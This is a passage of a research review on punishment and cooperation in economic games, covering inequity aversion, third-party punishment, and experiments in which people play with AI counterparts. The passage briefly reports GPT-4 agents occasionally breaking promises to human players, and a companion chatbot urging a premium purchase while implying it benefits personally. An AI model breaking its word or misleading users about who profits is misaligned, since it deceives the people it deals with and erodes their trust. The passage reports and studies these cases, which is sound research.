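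Group members who fine a free-rider have lost money because of him. In *Third-party punishment and social norms*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) tested whether people who had lost nothing would also pay to punish. In their first experiment, player A had 100 points and could give up to half of them to player B, who had none. Player C had 50 points and could spend them to reduce A's payoff. Twenty-two of these three-player groups, made up of students in Zurich, each played once.

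At every transfer below 50 points, about 60% of the observers chose to punish. If A gave nothing, the observers spent 14 points on average, which took 42 points from A. For every 10 points that A's transfer fell short of an equal split, the observers took away 8.4, so A still gained 1.6 points by keeping them.

In a similar experiment using a prisoner's dilemma, 46% of the 24 observers punished a player who had defected against a cooperator, 21% punished when both players had defected, and very few punished cooperators.

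Fehr and Fischbacher then compared punishment by outsiders with punishment by the players themselves. For every 10 more points a dictator kept, the recipient took away 13.6 points and an outsider took away 6.2. In the prisoner's dilemma, partners took 25 points on average from a defector, while outsiders took about 9 from someone who had defected against a cooperator. Defecting gained that player 10 points, so punishment by a partner made it a losing choice, and punishment by a single outsider almost did. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, repeat Fehr and Fischbacher's caution that outsiders' punishment may have fallen short because the design included only one outsider, when several could punish the same person.

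Willingness to punish meanness extends beyond students in rich countries. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran games with real money in a range of societies. Jarrett (2006) reports in *Was altruism borne out of a universal willingness to punish?* that people in all of them were more likely to punish sharing the less equal it was, though their willingness varied widely.

### Inequity aversion

An influential explanation is that people dislike unequal payoffs. In a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a player in a two-person game has

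utility = own payoff − α × (how far she is behind) − β × (how far she is ahead)

where at most one of the two gaps is above zero. The weight α (alpha) measures how much she minds being behind, and β (beta) how much she minds being ahead. The model assumes that β is no larger than α.

Suppose a proposer offers the responder 2 out of 10:

- If she accepts, she gets 2 and he gets 8. She is 6 behind, so her utility is 2 − 6α.
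- If she rejects, both get 0 and her utility is 0.
- She rejects if 2 − 6α is below zero, that is, if α is greater than 1/3.

By the same arithmetic, she rejects an offer of 1 if α exceeds 1/8, an offer of 3 if it exceeds 3/4, and an offer of 4 only if it exceeds 2. A population in which α varies from person to person would therefore reject low offers often and near-equal ones rarely, as people do.

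With more players, the model averages a player's gaps with all the others, and punishing becomes a coordination problem. When the free-rider has 44 tokens and the three full contributors have 24 each, a contributor who spends a token on a fine cuts the free-rider's lead over her from 20 to 18, but she falls one token behind each of the other two contributors. Her gaps still add up to 20 and she has a token less, so she won't punish alone, however large her α.

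If the other two contributors each spend a token on punishment, the free-rider drops to 38. If the third contributor joins them, she narrows her gap with the free-rider from 14 to 12 and gives up her one-token lead over each of the other two. This is worth a token to her if α + β exceeds 1.5. In the model, a contributor therefore punishes a free-rider only if she cares a lot about inequality and expects others to punish too.

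In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025), successive groups of ten undergraduates played a game in which the effectiveness of punishment depended on how many people chose to punish. Players could write messages to each other, and each new group received written advice from the one before or included some of its members. Later groups were better at punishing together.

### Intentions, anger and spite

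Other theories explain punishment by the target's intentions, the punisher's anger, or spite. In intention-based theories, people repay unkindness, so they mind an unfair split more if the proposer chose it. In the anger model of Dufwenberg and colleagues, punishment depends on how far the outcome falls short of what the punisher expected. A spiteful player wants to lower the other player's payoff regardless of what that player has done.

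If people cared only about unequal payoffs, they would reject the same offer equally often from a person and from a computer. In Sanfey et al., volunteers rejected low offers more often when they came from people, but in the three-person ultimatum game there was almost no difference.

Several of these theories have trouble explaining third-party punishment. If people only repay unkindness towards themselves, an outsider has no reason to punish. Inequity aversion can explain why an observer with 50 points punishes a dictator who keeps most of his 100, because the observer has less. But it can't explain why some observers with 40 points punished mutual defectors, who had 25 each. Those observers paid to widen a gap that was already in their favour.

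*New insights into conditional cooperation and punishment from a strategy method experiment* (Cheung, 2013) found that people punish a player more when that player contributes less and when a third player contributes more. The third player's contribution doesn't change the gap between the punisher and the target, so the second result suggests that punishers judge people partly against the rest of the group.

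Spite alone doesn't explain the punishment in the Zurich experiments, where cooperators received almost no punishment. It is a more plausible explanation in cities such as Muscat and Athens. *Explaining Antisocial Punishment* describes how findings that people punished cooperators led researchers to consider spite and extreme competitiveness as motives.

People who pay to punish are also not necessarily generous. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* first measured people's inclination to cooperate and then let them punish. Those inclined to free-ride punished about as much as those who cooperate when others do, and their punishment was similarly related to anger. This held across different prices of punishment. The price helps separate motives. When a fine costs the punisher as much as the target, the gap between their earnings stays the same, so dislike of that gap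 can't be the reason for punishing.

*Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) similarly found that adults with a record of extraordinary altruism rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game no more often than a comparison group.

### Is third-party punishment an artefact?

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, argued that the standard third-party experiment inflates the willingness to punish, for five reasons:

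- Observers can only punish or do nothing, so anyone who wants to take part, or makes a mistake, adds to the total.
- The victim sees the result, so observers may punish to look good.
- The strategy method shows observers a series of increasingly unfair choices, which hints that they should respond to unfairness.
- It also makes them predict their own anger, and people predict their feelings badly.
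- Observers who report anger may really feel envy, because the unfair player has more money than they do.

Pedersen and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid these problems. Three players each started with $5, and one of them, the dictator, took either nothing or $4 from another. The participant was either the victim or a witness. In a second round, with no one watching, the participant could give the former dictator money, do nothing, or pay to reduce the former dictator's money, at 25 cents per dollar removed. The dictator was a computer script, but participants believed they were playing with people.

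Of the 61 victims of unfairness, 13 (21%) removed at least $4, enough to cancel the unfair gain. Only 2 of the 65 witnesses (3%) did so, even though punishment was cheaper than usual. Witnesses of unfair treatment reported no more anger than witnesses of fair treatment once the researchers accounted for envy. However, the $4 threshold is demanding, and 11 of the witnesses (17%) paid something to punish.

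Pedersen and colleagues removed all the suspected causes at once, so their experiment can't show which of them matter. *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment* (Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand, 2025) varied two of them. Observers who started with less money reported more envy, but neither their starting money nor the strategy method significantly affected how much they punished.

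Konishi and Ohtsubo (2015), in *Does Dishonesty Really Invite Third-Party Punishment?*, tested the others in a game about lying. A player persuaded a partner to hand over 500 yen by promising to return 1,000 yen in one case and 1,300 in the other, but returned 1,000 in both. Observers also had 1,000 yen, so they had no reason to envy either player. An earlier version of the experiment had already avoided the strategy method, and 53% of observers in it punished the liar. Konishi and Ohtsubo added an option to reward and assured participants that neither the partner nor the experimenter they met would learn what they chose.

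With these changes, 9 of 33 observers (27%) punished the liar, and 2 of 33 punished the honest player. The sample is small, and the researchers excluded 14 people who said at debriefing that they doubted the other players existed. Still, the drop from 53% suggests that the lack of alternatives and the presence of an audience explain a good part of third-party punishment. The rest is hard to explain as a dislike of inequality, since punishing the liar created inequality where there had been none.

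Outsiders may have a personal reason to punish even when no one is watching. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* proposes that their urge to punish evolved to deter others from mistreating them. In the small groups where people evolved, someone who mistreated a neighbour might well mistreat an onlooker next, and people may react the same way to a stranger in a laboratory.

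### When punishment leaves a group better off

Most of these experiments test one or two versions of a game. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, by Mohammed Alsobay and colleagues, tested 360 versions with 7,100 online participants, who made 147,618 decisions. The versions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. The researchers used 320 versions to build a model that predicts the effect of punishment, and the other 40 to test it.

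Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment in the first batch and from 74% to 82% in the second. To measure whether groups ended up better off, Alsobay and colleagues used

normalised efficiency = (actual earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everybody contributes − earnings if nobody contributes)

after subtracting the costs of punishment from actual earnings. On this scale, punishment lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first batch and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, where the drop was on the edge of statistical significance. In a four-player game where everyone earns 20 tokens without cooperation and 32 with it, a fall from 0.71 to 0.63 would cost each player about one token per round.

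The measured effects varied widely around the average. In the second batch, where 8 to 12 groups played each version, punishment reduced efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. These extremes probably exaggerate the true range. The researchers estimate that real differences between settings account for only 37% of the variation in the measured effects, and chance accounts for the rest.

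Even so, their model explained 53% of the variation in efficiency across the new settings. The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople for forecasts. Each group's average forecast was barely more accurate than predicting the same outcome for every setting, and no individual was more accurate than the model.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Communication was by far the most important feature, and shuffling it increased the error by 60%. Punishment worked better when players could chat. Chat may help with the coordination problem in the inequity model, because players who can talk can agree on whom to fine and how much, but the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

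Several other features mattered only in combination:

- Longer games made punishment more effective if players could communicate, and less so if they could see each other's earnings.
- Starting the money in the common pool, so that players had to withdraw it, helped when they could withdraw any amount and hurt when they had to choose between all and nothing.

The option to reward others made punishment more beneficial whatever the other settings, but its effect on the predictions was small.

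The price of punishment and the damage it did hardly affected Alsobay and colleagues' predictions of how much a group would earn. This is consistent with the Virginia experiment, where people punished less as punishment became more expensive, because that experiment measured how often people punish rather than what they earn. A higher price may discourage both useful and wasteful fines, leaving earnings much the same. Alsobay and colleagues also warn that their model may have missed a real effect of price by fitting chance patterns in the first batch of data.

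## How is an AI counterpart put into an experiment?

In the experiments described so far, participants mostly faced other people, or scripts that they took for people. To put an AI in one of the seats, an experimenter has to decide where its moves will come from and what to tell participants about it. The moves usually come from one of four sources:

- other participants, whom the experimenter presents as machines
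- a scripted agent, which follows a fixed rule written for the experiment, such as contributing nothing in every round
- a replay, in which a program reproduces choices that people made in earlier sessions
- a live model, usually a large language model, which makes its own choices during the game

A script gives the experimenter exact control because it can send every participant the same threat and carry it out equally often. A live model is closer to what people meet outside the laboratory, but it may word each threat differently and fail to carry some out.

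### A taxonomy of AI experiments

Alekseev and Strobel (2026), in *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, classify designs with a decision tree of three questions:

- Is the AI only a label? If so, the experiment is conceptual.
- If not, did researchers build the AI only for a study? If so, the experiment is stylised.
- If not, does the experiment take place in a controlled setting? If so, it is quasi-natural. Otherwise it is natural.

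The table gives their ratings, from 1 (low) to 4 (high). These are what Alekseev and Strobel expect of a typical study, not measurements.

| Type | Realism | Control over the AI | Ease of running and repeating | Breadth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 1 | not applicable | 4 | 4 |
| Stylised | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quasi-natural | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Natural | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Scripts and replays are stylised counterparts, while a commercial language model playing in a laboratory is a quasi-natural one. Alekseev and Strobel describe one quasi-natural experiment that used a robot with a humanlike face, which engineers had developed for uses such as autism therapy. The robot promised to cooperate, which raised trust only among participants who saw it as humanlike.

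Their examples of natural experiments include one at a Chinese financial company, where a voice chatbot made sales calls to real customers. The chatbot sold as much as the best human workers, but telling customers they were talking to a chatbot cut sales by about 80%. This result is directly useful to the company, but other researchers would struggle to repeat the experiment without access to the company's customers and software.

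Alekseev and Strobel classify AIs by whether researchers built them for a study, because this is easier to judge than how sophisticated they are. The distinction is blurry for language models, because the instructions researchers write can greatly change how a commercial model plays. The taxonomy also leaves out what the experimenter tells participants. A script that participants take for a person and one they know is a script both count as stylised, though people may treat them very differently.

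### Separating belief from behaviour

If people cooperate less with a machine than with a person, they may be reacting to the fact that it is a machine or to the way it plays. The problem is worst in repeated games, where one odd move by the machine can set off several rounds of retaliation. Comparing people who play a live model with people who play each other can't separate the two causes. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) had the further problem that its human pairs came from an earlier experiment.

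One method is to change only what people believe about whether they face an AI. Alekseev and Strobel describe two experiments that did this in simulated financial markets, by Farjam and Kirchkamp and by Jacob Leal and Hanaki. The experimenters told some traders that their market might include trading algorithms and told other traders nothing. None of the markets contained algorithms, so any difference in how the two groups traded had to come from their beliefs.

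Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, applied the same idea to a public goods game. Nearly 2,000 people played in groups of four for 20 rounds, with 20 tokens per round and the usual multiplier of 1.6. All the players were human. The experimenters correctly told players in some groups that the other three were people, but told players in other groups that the other three were machines, described as computer programs that make decisions.

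This experiment uses a label design, which changes only whether participants are told that their counterpart is human or AI. It measures the machine penalty, the drop in cooperation when people believe their partner is a machine. In the basic game, where players saw only the group's total contribution, the penalty was between 2.4 and 4.0 tokens per round (95% confidence interval), or 12% to 20% of what each player had to spend. When players could see each person's contribution, it was between 1.5 and 5.8 tokens. The penalty also persisted when players could only reward or only punish each other, but not when they could do both.

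Makovi and colleagues argue that since all the partners were human, only the machine penalty can explain the gap. This is true of the group as a whole, but the gap doesn't directly measure each individual's reluctance. All four members of a "machine" group falsely believed their partners were machines. If each started by contributing a little less, each would also have seen a smaller total and had a reason to cut back further. The measured penalty therefore probably combines people's initial reluctance with their reactions to each other's lower contributions. The researchers also recruited participants for different conditions on different days and treated this as random assignment, which is usually reasonable but weaker than true randomisation.

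### Deception and the alternatives to it

A label design that puts people behind the "machine" label requires the experimenter to lie. Makovi and colleagues defend this mainly by arguing that no honest method would have answered their question. They needed participants to believe they were playing with machines, but the partners had to behave as variedly as real people. They argue that they couldn't have used data from human-only groups, because people behave differently when they think their partners are machines. They add that psychologists and sociologists routinely use this kind of deception and explain it to participants afterwards. Outside the laboratory, people are often wrong about whether they are dealing with a machine.

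Experimental economists generally reject deception, mainly because participants who expect lies will stop believing instructions, including true ones in other researchers' experiments. Makovi and colleagues, citing work by Charness and colleagues, reply that many economists now think deception should be allowed in cases like theirs. But they concede that on recruitment platforms where deception is common, people may assume that a supposed human is really a program, which would shrink the measured penalty. Such doubts would be especially damaging in an experiment on threats, because a threat works only if its target believes it.

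There are several honest alternatives, each with its own cost.

One way to avoid deceiving participants is to tell them about a possibility that is real. According to Alekseev and Strobel, traders in both market experiments had a real chance of interacting with algorithms, even though the treatments of interest contained none. Experimenters can then honestly tell people that they may meet a machine, but they still can't honestly say that a particular human partner is one.

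Another method is to replay human choices. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, first recorded how often people cooperated with each other in several games. They then programmed an AI to cooperate equally often and told participants that they were playing with an AI, so no human had to pose as a machine. Karpus and colleagues describe this as free of deception, though they told participants that the AI "makes its own choices", which overstates what a program does when it reproduces recorded frequencies. Replay is much simpler in a game with one move than in a repeated game, where a convincing replay would have to reproduce how people respond to each possible history of play.

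A third method is to ask each participant for two decisions, one in case the partner is human and one in case it is an AI. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, did this with ChatGPT, which actually made some of the decisions. Either answer could determine what a participant earned. But someone who makes the two decisions side by side can see what the experiment is about, and may treat the AI differently because the researchers seem to expect it.

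Finally, experimenters can withhold whether the counterpart is a person or a machine without lying about it, but they then give up control over what each participant believes. In half of the treatments in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), participants knew only that they were interacting with "intelligent machines or humans".

### The machine penalty in one-shot games

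Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, each of whom played one game once. The researchers wanted to know whether people cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish or because they are more willing to take advantage of machines. So in most of the games, they also asked participants to predict their partner's choice.

The games included the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, a trust game and the Stag Hunt. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 while leaving the first player nothing. In the Stag Hunt, the players do best if they both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

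Dvorak and colleagues used versions of three of these games with 2,905 people recruited in the United Kingdom. The table compares the results.

| Decision | Karpus: human partner | Karpus: AI partner | Dvorak: human partner | Dvorak: AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player trusts | 74% | 78% | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game, second player repays trust | 75% | 34% | returns 2.55 of 6 | returns 2.35 of 6 |
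| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperates | 49% | 36% | 56% | 49% |
| Chicken, cooperates | 69% | 56% | not played | not played |
| Stag Hunt, cooperates | 86% | 80% | 76% | 70% |

In Karpus and colleagues' experiments, people expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from humans. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, 52% expected the AI to cooperate and 59% expected a human to, a difference not statistically significant. But among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and only 54% with the AI. This suggests people were exploiting the AI rather than protecting themselves from it.

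Cooperation dropped most among second players in the trust game, who already knew that the AI had trusted them. In the Stag Hunt, where defecting against a cooperative partner means earning less, the drop was small and not significant. People therefore don't seem willing to earn less just to finish ahead of an AI.

In the last experiment, Karpus and colleagues used a new game in which the partner could take a risk purely to help the participant. Of those who received this help, 43% repaid a human and 22% repaid an AI. Participants also reported feeling less guilty about exploiting the AI.

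The evidence is weaker for the two simultaneous games. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and got p-values of 0.028 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.025 for Chicken. With two-tailed tests, both would be just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. When the researchers repeated Chicken with different descriptions of the AI, more people cooperated with it. But they ran these sessions during the COVID-19 pandemic and think people may also have become more averse to risk, so they can't attribute the change to the descriptions alone.

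In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, people treated the AI worse than a human in all four decisions compared in the table, and the sample was large enough that the gaps were clearly significant. People also offered the AI less in the ultimatum game (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.81 for a human) and coordinated less predictably with it. Participants received no feedback between games, so they can't have been reacting to ChatGPT's choices. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

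The two sets of experiments had different results on mistrust. First players in Karpus and colleagues' trust game trusted the AI as much as a human, while those in Dvorak and colleagues' version trusted it 12 percentage points less. Dvorak and colleagues' participants also rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people. This may be partly because they knew they were dealing with ChatGPT and may already have had opinions about it. Making the two decisions together may also have encouraged them to look for a difference.

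Second players, however, treated the AI much better in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that the AI played for another participant, who received whatever it earned.

### What disclosure changes

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a human or a bot and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Comparing human and bot partners with the same label shows the effect of how the partner plays, while comparing the two labels for the same kind of partner shows the effect of what participants believe about their partner.

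The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing with bots. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people did not get over their initial bias against bots even after many rounds with a cooperative one.

The bots' skill and people's bias against them work in opposite directions. If Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had compared only openly identified bots with openly identified humans, they might have seen little difference, missed both effects, and concluded that people don't mind playing with machines.

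Dvorak and colleagues tested how people behave when they don't know whether a person or ChatGPT made a decision. In some treatments, participants could secretly delegate their choices to ChatGPT, and they did so 41% of the time, compared with 38% when their partners would know. People who didn't know who had made their partner's decision behaved much as they did towards a known human, although they expected others to delegate. The machine penalty thus seems to depend on knowing, rather than just suspecting, that the partner is a machine.

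### Groups in which the label made little difference

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people in a group with one scripted agent for ten rounds of a public goods game. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. In each round, players could contribute up to 100 tokens, and the multiplier was 1.5. The agent always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Players saw only the group's total.

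Among the 236 participants in the final sample, those in groups with a member labelled "AI" contributed 0.4 tokens less on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens, or 5% of what players had to spend, a threshold they chose after registering their plans. But Makovi and colleagues found a penalty of at least 12% in the basic game, so a lack of precision is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two results.

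However, the interval is probably too narrow. The analysis treats participants as independent, but the members of each three-person group influenced one another's contributions, and there were only about 80 groups. The label may also not have convinced everyone, since 44 participants (18.6%) said at the end that they had doubted the description of their group. Excluding them made the estimate less precise but did not produce a significant effect.

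A more important limitation is that players could not tell what the fourth member was doing. The agent's strategy had no significant effect on their contributions, even though one version gave everything and another gave nothing, so it is not surprising that they did not respond to its label either. The experiment shows that people may treat an AI normally when it is an anonymous minority in a group, but not that they would do so if they could see it free-riding.

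Makovi and colleagues found some evidence that the number of machines matters. In an exploratory part of their basic game, they told players that only one or two of the other three group members were machines. These groups contributed as much as groups that believed everyone was human. The penalty may therefore appear only when people think no other person will benefit from their contribution, or when they no longer feel part of a human group, but neither experiment can distinguish these explanations.

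### Can a machine earn equal cooperation?

Wang and colleagues tried to overcome the machine penalty by changing how the machine plays. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in each round. Before choosing, the two players exchanged four messages, two from each side. Some students played with each other and others with agents running on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers' instructions gave each agent one of three personas:

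- a cooperative agent tried to help its partner
- a selfish agent tried to maximise its own score
- a fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on its own

When students knew that their partners were machines, they cooperated with the fair agents about as often as other students did with each other (p = 0.3). They cooperated significantly less with both the cooperative and the selfish agents. The lower cooperation with the cooperative agents fits Karpus and colleagues' finding that people exploit a machine they expect to be kind.

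Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents overcome the machine penalty. But their comparison changes the partner's behaviour as well as its label, so students may still have been reluctant to cooperate with machines, and the agents' skill may have offset that reluctance. There are signs of both. Fair agents reached agreements to cooperate more often than pairs of students did, and students rated the agents' messages as clearer and more courteous. Yet students broke their promises to agents more often than their promises to each other.

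Wang and colleagues report that their main results were the same in the treatments that withheld the partner's identity, so cooperative and selfish agents did worse than humans even without a machine label. Much of that gap must have come from how the agents behaved, unless most students guessed what they were playing with.

The fair agents also sometimes broke their promises. Across the three personas, people cooperated most with agents that broke promises occasionally and least with those that broke them very often. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respect a partner who is willing to cooperate but ready to stop when others don't. Occasionally breaking a promise might make a machine harder to exploit, much as a credible threat would. But the effect of promise-breaking is uncertain, because the personas also differed in what they wrote and the researchers did not vary promise-breaking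 on its own.

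## Does it matter who gains or loses when a machine is paid or fined?

A fine hurts people because they want the money, but a program has no use for money, and most people seem to know this. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) describes a survey in which 299 people rated whether machines need or desire money. The average answer was 26 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 83 for humans. The average rose to 65 when the question was whether machines can behave as if they want money because someone programmed them to.

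Outside the laboratory, a machine's earnings usually go to a company, though this is not always obvious to users. When von Schenk and colleagues asked Replika, a companion chatbot, whether to buy its premium version, it encouraged them and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT made no direct recommendation and said it did not personally benefit from payments, but did not mention that OpenAI would earn the money.

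### What happens to the machine's earnings

Von Schenk and colleagues checked the instructions of 160 experiments on cooperation between people and machines. They found five ways of handling the machine's earnings, and a fine means something different under each.

| What the instructions say about the machine's earnings | Experiments | Who loses if someone fines the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer receives them | 2 | A person partly responsible for what the machine does |
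| An uninvolved person, or "token player", receives them | 7 | A person who had no part in it |
| The machine keeps them | 14 | Nobody, since the machine can't spend them |
| Nobody receives them | 5 | Nobody |
| Nothing | 132 | Whoever the participant imagines |

So in more than four-fifths of the experiments, participants had to guess whether they were taking money from anyone. If the machine's winnings return to the laboratory, as in one experiment mentioned earlier, a fine presumably hurts nobody.

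### What inequity aversion predicts

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, α measures how much a responder dislikes having less than the other player. If a person offers her 2 out of 10, she rejects the offer when α exceeds 1/3. If a machine makes the same offer and she thinks the machine's 8 belong to nobody, she doesn't have less than anyone. Accepting is then worth 2 to her and rejecting is worth 0, so she accepts whatever her α.

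She may also be unsure whether anyone receives the money, or care less about a person she reaches only through a machine. Suppose she counts a fraction *s* of the machine's earnings as somebody's. She is then behind by 8*s* − 2, if this is above zero, and she rejects if

α > 2 / (8*s* − 2)

The threshold rises from the usual 1/3 at *s* = 1 to 1 at *s* = 1/2. At *s* = 1/4 or below, she never rejects. Even mild doubt about whether anyone receives the machine's money should therefore greatly reduce rejections.

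The same applies to fines in a public goods game. If nobody receives a free-riding machine's tokens, a contributor who pays to remove them doesn't narrow an earnings gap with any other person, and falls behind the other contributors.

If a human beneficiary receives what the machine earns, the model predicts that the motive to punish returns. But the model includes only payoffs. A responder who wants to punish unkindness has no reason to hurt the beneficiary, who usually did not make the offer. If she cares about the beneficiary at all, she should be less willing to reject. The two accounts therefore predict opposite effects of adding a human beneficiary to the instructions.

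### Sharing with a machine that earns for someone

Von Schenk and colleagues compared all five arrangements in one online experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of whom made decisions. Some played a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. They made 30 choices between two divisions, one of which was better for themselves. Others played a reciprocity game, in which the partner moved first, either fixing the payoffs or letting the participant choose between two divisions. Letting the participant choose was sometimes kind and sometimes unkind. The experimenters trained the machine to imitate people's first moves.

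Each participant faced one type of partner. The last column shows how much weight participants gave to the partner's money, relative to their own, when they were ahead.

| Partner | Chose the less selfish division | Weight on partner's money when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| Machine, another participant receives its earnings | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| Machine, programmer receives its earnings | 23.5% | 0.25 |
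| Machine, nothing said | 14.5% | about 0 |
| Machine keeps its earnings | 13.4% | about 0 |
| Machine, nobody receives its earnings | 9.4% | about 0 |

Giving a machine a human beneficiary closed roughly 70% of the gap between how people treated a human partner and how they treated a machine whose earnings went to nobody. In the dictator game alone, a token player almost doubled people's willingness to share compared with saying nothing about who received the machine's earnings, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's project summary, *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*. The weights people put on a partner's payoff imply that a participant who was ahead would give up about £0.53 to raise a human partner's payoff by £1, about £0.31 if the partner was a machine with a human beneficiary, and almost nothing for any other machine.

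People's choices did not differ significantly between the treatments where the programmer benefited and those where an uninvolved participant did. The programmer was one of the experimenters, who kept the money for the research budget. When nobody received the machine's earnings, the money presumably stayed in the same budget, so the programmer and no-beneficiary treatments differed mainly in their descriptions. Yet people chose the less selfish division more than twice as often when they read that a programmer would benefit as when they read that nobody would.

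These results measure generosity, so they are much weaker evidence about punishment. The relevant weight for punishment is the one people give to their partner's money when they are behind, which was −0.07 with a human partner. The average participant would therefore pay only about £0.06 to destroy £1 of the partner's money. Rejecting an offer of $2 out of $10 costs 25 cents per dollar destroyed, and a standard fine costs 33 cents, so a player with this average weight would neither reject the offer nor impose the fine, even with a human partner.

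The weight ranged from −0.12 to 0.04 with machines. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people dislike being behind a machine as much as being behind a human. But the weight was already so close to zero with a human partner that removing the beneficiary could hardly reduce it.

The reciprocity game has a similar limitation. Participants reacted to how the partner had treated them only when a human received the partner's earnings, and even then the weight they put on the partner's payoff rose by 0.10 after an unkind move instead of falling. Von Schenk and colleagues think this reflects general goodwill, since every first move in their game was either kind or unkind, with no neutral move for comparison. They also used the strategy method, which may miss punishment that people would carry out in anger.

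In a further analysis, von Schenk and colleagues sorted participants into types and classified 55% of those whose partner's earnings went to nobody as "spiteful", compared with 11% of those with a human partner. This may not mean that people enjoy hurting machines, because the paper also reports that when no human benefited, most people took the larger sum for themselves and only a small fraction gave up money to help the machine or to destroy its payoff.

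### What people assume when nobody tells them

People who were told nothing about the machine's earnings shared about as little as those who were told that the machine kept its earnings. Afterwards, 42% of the players who had been told nothing wrote that nobody received the money. Von Schenk and colleagues then showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play. Only 18% of them said that nobody received the money, and 21% said that the experimenter kept it, compared with 4% of players.

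Von Schenk and colleagues interpret this as self-serving, with players preferring to believe that nobody loses when they take more. The comparison supports this, although a different assistant classified each set of answers and some players may have formed their beliefs while playing. If they are right, the same player might think differently about a machine that had just cheated her, because wanting revenge would give her a reason to believe that the fine will hurt somebody.

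### Rejecting an offer when a bystander would lose

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) tested the two opposite predictions more directly. They had 78 people in Osaka, mostly students, play ten rounds of bargaining over 100 points. A responder who rejected the first offer could make a counteroffer, but by then her points were worth only 40% of their original value. If the first offer and the two later offers all failed, both players got nothing.

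One group played with other people. A second played with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model whose points counted towards nobody's payment. In a third group, each participant had a 50% chance of receiving her own earnings and otherwise received what the AI had earned in the same role against someone else, so the AI's points could become another participant's money.

| Proposer | Offers below 50 points | Rejected |
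|---|---|---|
| Human | 102 | 15 (14.7%) |
| AI, nobody receives its points | 129 | 18 (14.0%) |
| AI, another participant may receive its points | 126 | 3 (2.4%) |

Inequity aversion predicts that people will reject fewer unfair offers from an AI when nobody receives its points, and more when somebody might. The results gave little support to either part of this prediction. People rejected unfair offers from the AI about as often as unfair offers from humans when nobody would receive its points, but almost never when somebody might. This fits the idea that people don't want to hurt a bystander.

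The rejections in the second group were not attempts to earn more. The AI almost always offered 40 points. A responder who rejected that could get at most 40 points in the next stage (40% of 100), and only by demanding everything. After each of the 18 rejections, the responder made a counteroffer worth less to her than the offer she had turned down.

Some of these people may still have been learning the game. In later rounds, responders accepted nearly all the AI's unfair offers, and over the last five they were significantly more likely to accept an unfair offer from the AI than from a person. So when nobody received the AI's points, experienced players behaved more as inequity aversion predicts, though the result when a person received them still contradicts the theory.

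People may also reject a machine's offer for reasons unrelated to the machine's payoff. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, by Treiman, Ho and Kool, reports an ultimatum game in which participants gave up money to teach an AI to be fair. Others may dislike dealing with machines. Fu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Erlei and colleagues, *For What It's Worth*, in which many responders preferred to bargain with a human even if it cost them money.

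The beneficiary result needs repeating with more people. Each group had only 26 members, and the simplest statistical test treats repeated decisions by the same person as independent. Participants also learned from the instructions only that their own payment might depend on the AI's earnings, so they had to work out for themselves that their choices could affect someone else. This payment rule meant that each participant could gain when other people treated the AI well, which may have encouraged them to treat it well too.

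An earlier one-shot experiment by Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, reported in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that people were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when an algorithm's earnings benefited a human. This result alone doesn't show whether people helped or hurt that human, because a proposer forgoes money by offering more, which helps the human, while a responder forgoes it by rejecting an offer, which hurts the human.

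### When a person behind the machine makes little difference

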